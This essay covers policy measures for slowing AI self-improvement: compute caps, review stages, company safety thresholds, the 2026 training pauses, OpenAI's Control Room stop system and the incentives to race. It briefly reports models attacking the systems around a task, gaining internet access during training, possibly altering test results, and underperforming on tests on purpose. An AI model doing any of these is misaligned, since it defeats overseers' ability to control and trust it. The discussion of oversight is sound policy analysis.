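People still supply the chips, electricity and money for AI research, so in principle they can slow it down. They could restrict the inputs, make each round of improvement take longer, or limit how much each round improves AI. They could also demand better information to notice in time when a limit is needed.

| Measure | What it acts on | What an inspector would check | Record by November 2026 |
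|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Size of training runs, number of experiments | Chips, electricity use, records of computing jobs | Some laws attach duties to large training runs but don't cap them |
| Minimum time between generations | Generation time | Dates of training runs and of first internal use | No public case |
| Human decisions at set stages | The slowest step of each turn | Who approved what, and how long they spent on it | Companies follow their own rules |
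| Limit on capability gain per month | The result of each turn | Independent tests, including tests of unreleased models | No public case |
| Threshold that triggers a halt | The whole loop, once the threshold is crossed | The same tests, and AI's share of any speed-up | Company thresholds, leading mostly to safeguards and delays |
| Evaluators inside companies | What outsiders know | Whether evaluators see the data and can publish their findings | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
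| Reports of generation times | What outsiders know | The company's reports against its training records | No public case |

### Limits on computers

In the growth equation for fully automated research, computing power appears as C^λ. If λ is 0.6, halving the computing power makes progress 34% slower at any given level of efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.5 times as long. The growth exponent stays the same, however, so progress that would have accelerated anyway still accelerates. A cap on computing power would slow research more if experiments are the bottleneck, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

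Better algorithms also weaken a fixed cap on computing power. If efficiency triples every year, after two years a company can stay under the cap and train a model that would originally have needed nine times the computing power the cap allows. A cap that covers only final training runs could also miss most of the computing used in the feedback loop, because experiments may use far more than those runs do.

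Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. But the same chips can both serve customers and run experiments, so inspectors would also need records of what the chips did. Existing law is much less strict. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra testing and reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't forbid training such models.

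### Limits on time

A minimum time between generations would rule out infinite growth under Ord's theorem, but it wouldn't limit the size of each step. Companies could also keep training an existing model and deny that the result was a new generation.

A rule about release dates would not cover much of the feedback loop, because companies use their models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with the unreleased models that METR examined. The rule would have to apply from the day a model begins to help with research.

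Even without a limit on the pace, companies could report the same dates, which would provide the figures Ord recommends watching. Suppose successive generations took 6, 4 and 2.7 months, each a third less than the one before. If that trend continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 18 months. Three figures aren't enough to show that the trend will continue, but they would give a government reason to look more closely.

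Requiring human decisions also lengthens each turn of the loop, but it is hard to choose how many to require. According to *2027*, published in the newsletter therandomarchivist, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If each agent needed a one-minute human decision once a day, the decisions would occupy about 63 people working eight-hour days. Hourly decisions, day and night, would occupy 1,500.

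Reviews at a few important stages are more practical. A company could require one before a large training run, before the new model gets access to research tools, and before release. If each review took two weeks, every generation of models would take at least six weeks. Signed forms would show that a review had happened but not that the reviewers understood what they approved. Inspectors could learn more from how long the reviewers spent and how often they refused approval.

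### A limit on capability gains

A monthly limit on capability gains would directly restrict what people worry about, but it is hard to enforce. If the limit is 2 ECI points a month and each score has a typical error of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a typical error of about 1.4 points. A model that really gained 2 points could then easily appear to have gained 0.6 or 3.4. A yearly limit of 24 points would make compliance much easier to judge, because the error would still be about 1.4 points, but a company could use the whole allowance in one month.

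The company also learns how capable a model is only after training it. The rule would have to specify what happens to a model that exceeds the limit, for example that nobody may use it for research until the limit rises to the model's level. Models that recognise tests, or developers who want a low score, could make the gain look smaller than it is.

### What evaluators have been able to do

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in the February 2026 report. This outside evaluation was valuable because METR could publish its disagreement, but weak because METR had no power to stop anything.

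The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR saw much more data for the later assessment of research speed, but the redactions were heavy.

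Private access still revealed details that outsiders couldn't have found about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The public August report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between the two versions is small, but it matters because Anthropic's own safety threshold is a doubling.

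### Anthropic's threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's models meet it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also meet it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as they ever did over at least three model generations without significant help from AI,
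- automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, is dated 26 October. In an amendment filed shortly before METR's assessment appeared, the company said it "may imminently meet" its definition of what it called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold in mid-July. Its estimate of the speed-up is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic is above or below a factor of 2. But the definition also counts a doubling that the company expects, so Anthropic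 doesn't have to wait for a precise measurement.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and attempt unusually ambitious security projects. It also plans to publish the results in risk reports that at least one independent outsider reviews.

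The policy also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals and that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's promises used to be stronger. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced that policy's replacement in February, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

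### OpenAI's levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two safety thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs would show this: an AI research scientist better than any human, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

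At the High level, OpenAI must have strong security controls. At the Critical level, the 2025 text requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The halt can end as soon as the company decides which safeguards are adequate and puts them in place.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches the High level for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. On one test reported by therandomarchivist, Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by 43% and Sol by 15%.

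OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour and strengthening the isolation of internal training and tests. One danger it considered was that a model could quietly alter test results or training data that researchers later rely on. Reaching High led to more safeguards but did not prevent the model's release.

Both companies set their own thresholds, judge whether they have crossed them, and can rewrite them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading company to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects a company to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment means little.

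### The pauses of 2026

Companies did interrupt their work in 2026, as a response to security incidents and not to accelerating research.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its leading models, including part of Astra's | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer |
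| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October, after an incident on 20 September |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 followed in November |

OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it used the summer pause to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also tested whether models would attack the systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own simulated tests, and another of its models got limited internet access during training a few weeks later.

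OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, an article in Russian, describes a central system called Control Room. Every research job has its own identifier, and the software running a model must get permission before producing output. If someone stops the job, output ends within 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also trigger a stop, and if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. When training resumed in October, OpenAI also cut the models off from the internet.

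These pauses show that a company can stop a training run, fix a problem and continue. They are little evidence of whether it would stop for a year rather than two weeks, or while a competitor caught up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut.

### Calls to slow down together

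On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported giving evaluators access similar to that of employees.

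OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Donald Trump rejected it. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. These talks could make later limits possible, but they don't restrict training runs.

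Even companies that support a slowdown have reasons not to begin one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down by itself, and reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (RSI). Google is working on RSI too. In October its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill".

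### Why it is hard to slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how each company rates each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Two governments can face the same problem.

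Verification can change this. Suppose both companies have agreed to slow down, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a company that secretly races, early enough for the other to start racing too. Cheating then brings 2 if the inspectors catch it and 4 if they don't, or 4 − 2q on average. This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if q is above one half. The inspectors don't have to be perfect, but they have to be fast, because a few months of cheating can bring a large lead when capabilities double quickly.

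Verification doesn't help a company that expects its rival to race anyway, because the company still gets 1 from slowing down and 2 from racing. An agreement therefore has to assure each side that the other will start slowing down too. One way to begin is with commitments like those in Anthropic's policy that apply only when the company is confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. This gets harder with more participants. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is only 59%.

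The result also depends on how dangerous a race is. If both companies think that racing together would be a disaster worth 0 to each, a company gains by slowing down even while the other races. By contrast, Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is serious but convenient for a company that wants to continue, and every competitor can make it.

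Records like those in Control Room could help with verification. An inspector could see which jobs ran and look for work outside the system by comparing those jobs with the number of chips and the electricity used. Computing power is easier to verify than ideas, because a better training method can fit in a short file. Inspectors also learn secrets that could help rivals go faster, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report.

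### The case against limits

Slower AI progress also delays its benefits. Suppose a drug would save 100,000 lives a year and a limit delays it by six months, so 50,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. If the same limit cuts 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it saves 100,000 lives on average. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, so people who agree on the reasoning can still disagree about the limit.

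The same ability can also be both dangerous and useful. While being tested on attacks, Astra found two unknown security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI says it is reporting them to the software's maintainers. An attacker could have used those flaws, but fixing them removes that risk.

Limits may bind only the companies that were already careful. Work could move to countries without limits, or to companies too small for the rules to cover. A temporary ban could also end with a sudden jump. If chip supply grows 3.3-fold and algorithms improve threefold during a one-year ban on large training runs, the first run after the ban could have about ten times the effective computing power of the last run before it. People would have little experience with models between those two levels. A ban that also covered chips and smaller experiments would reduce the jump, but would cost more and be harder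 to enforce.

A rule against using AI to improve AI would be far too broad. It would forbid an engineer's coding assistant, a program that removes duplicates from training data, and much of the software used to design chips. It would also forbid the agents that Chen and colleagues used to correct faults in other models, and the monitors that watch for misbehaviour during training.

A narrower rule could forbid companies from letting AI develop its successors without effective human control. It would not restrict ordinary tools, and many people who oppose broader limits could accept it. But METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, so such a rule would hardly have affected the acceleration METR measured. A rule based on the measured rate of progress would cover acceleration of this kind, but governments would first need access to the evidence that Anthropic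 removed from METR's report.
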